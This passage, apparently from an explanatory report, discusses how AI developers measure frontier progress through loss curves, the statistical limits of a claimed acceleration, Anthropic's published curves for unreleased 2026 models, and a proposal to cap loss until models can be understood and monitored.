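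A shift to reinforcement learning can't explain that bend, because OpenAI took the measurements before that stage. The bend is therefore evidence against attributing all the industry's recent progress to reasoning. But the ratio of seven comes from only 13 models and a break date chosen by searching the data, and the old slope was close to zero, which inflates the ratio. OpenAI also measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. If AI systems wrote some of that code, newer models might predict it better for reasons unrelated to general ability.

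In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and index scores. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining but a flawed basis for limits, partly because it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. The charts run from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. This gap again fits either a new jump or a continued fast pace, and it will take results from the models of early 2027 to tell which.

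Pachocki proposes that each developer adopt limits on loss and other measures, and not pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a rule needs no break test because it compares one model's score with a fixed number. It therefore avoids the choice of breakpoint and the short late segment that produced a range from 1.86 to 4.3. It would also apply whether people or AI had improved the model, so it would not depend on evidence that only the developer can see.
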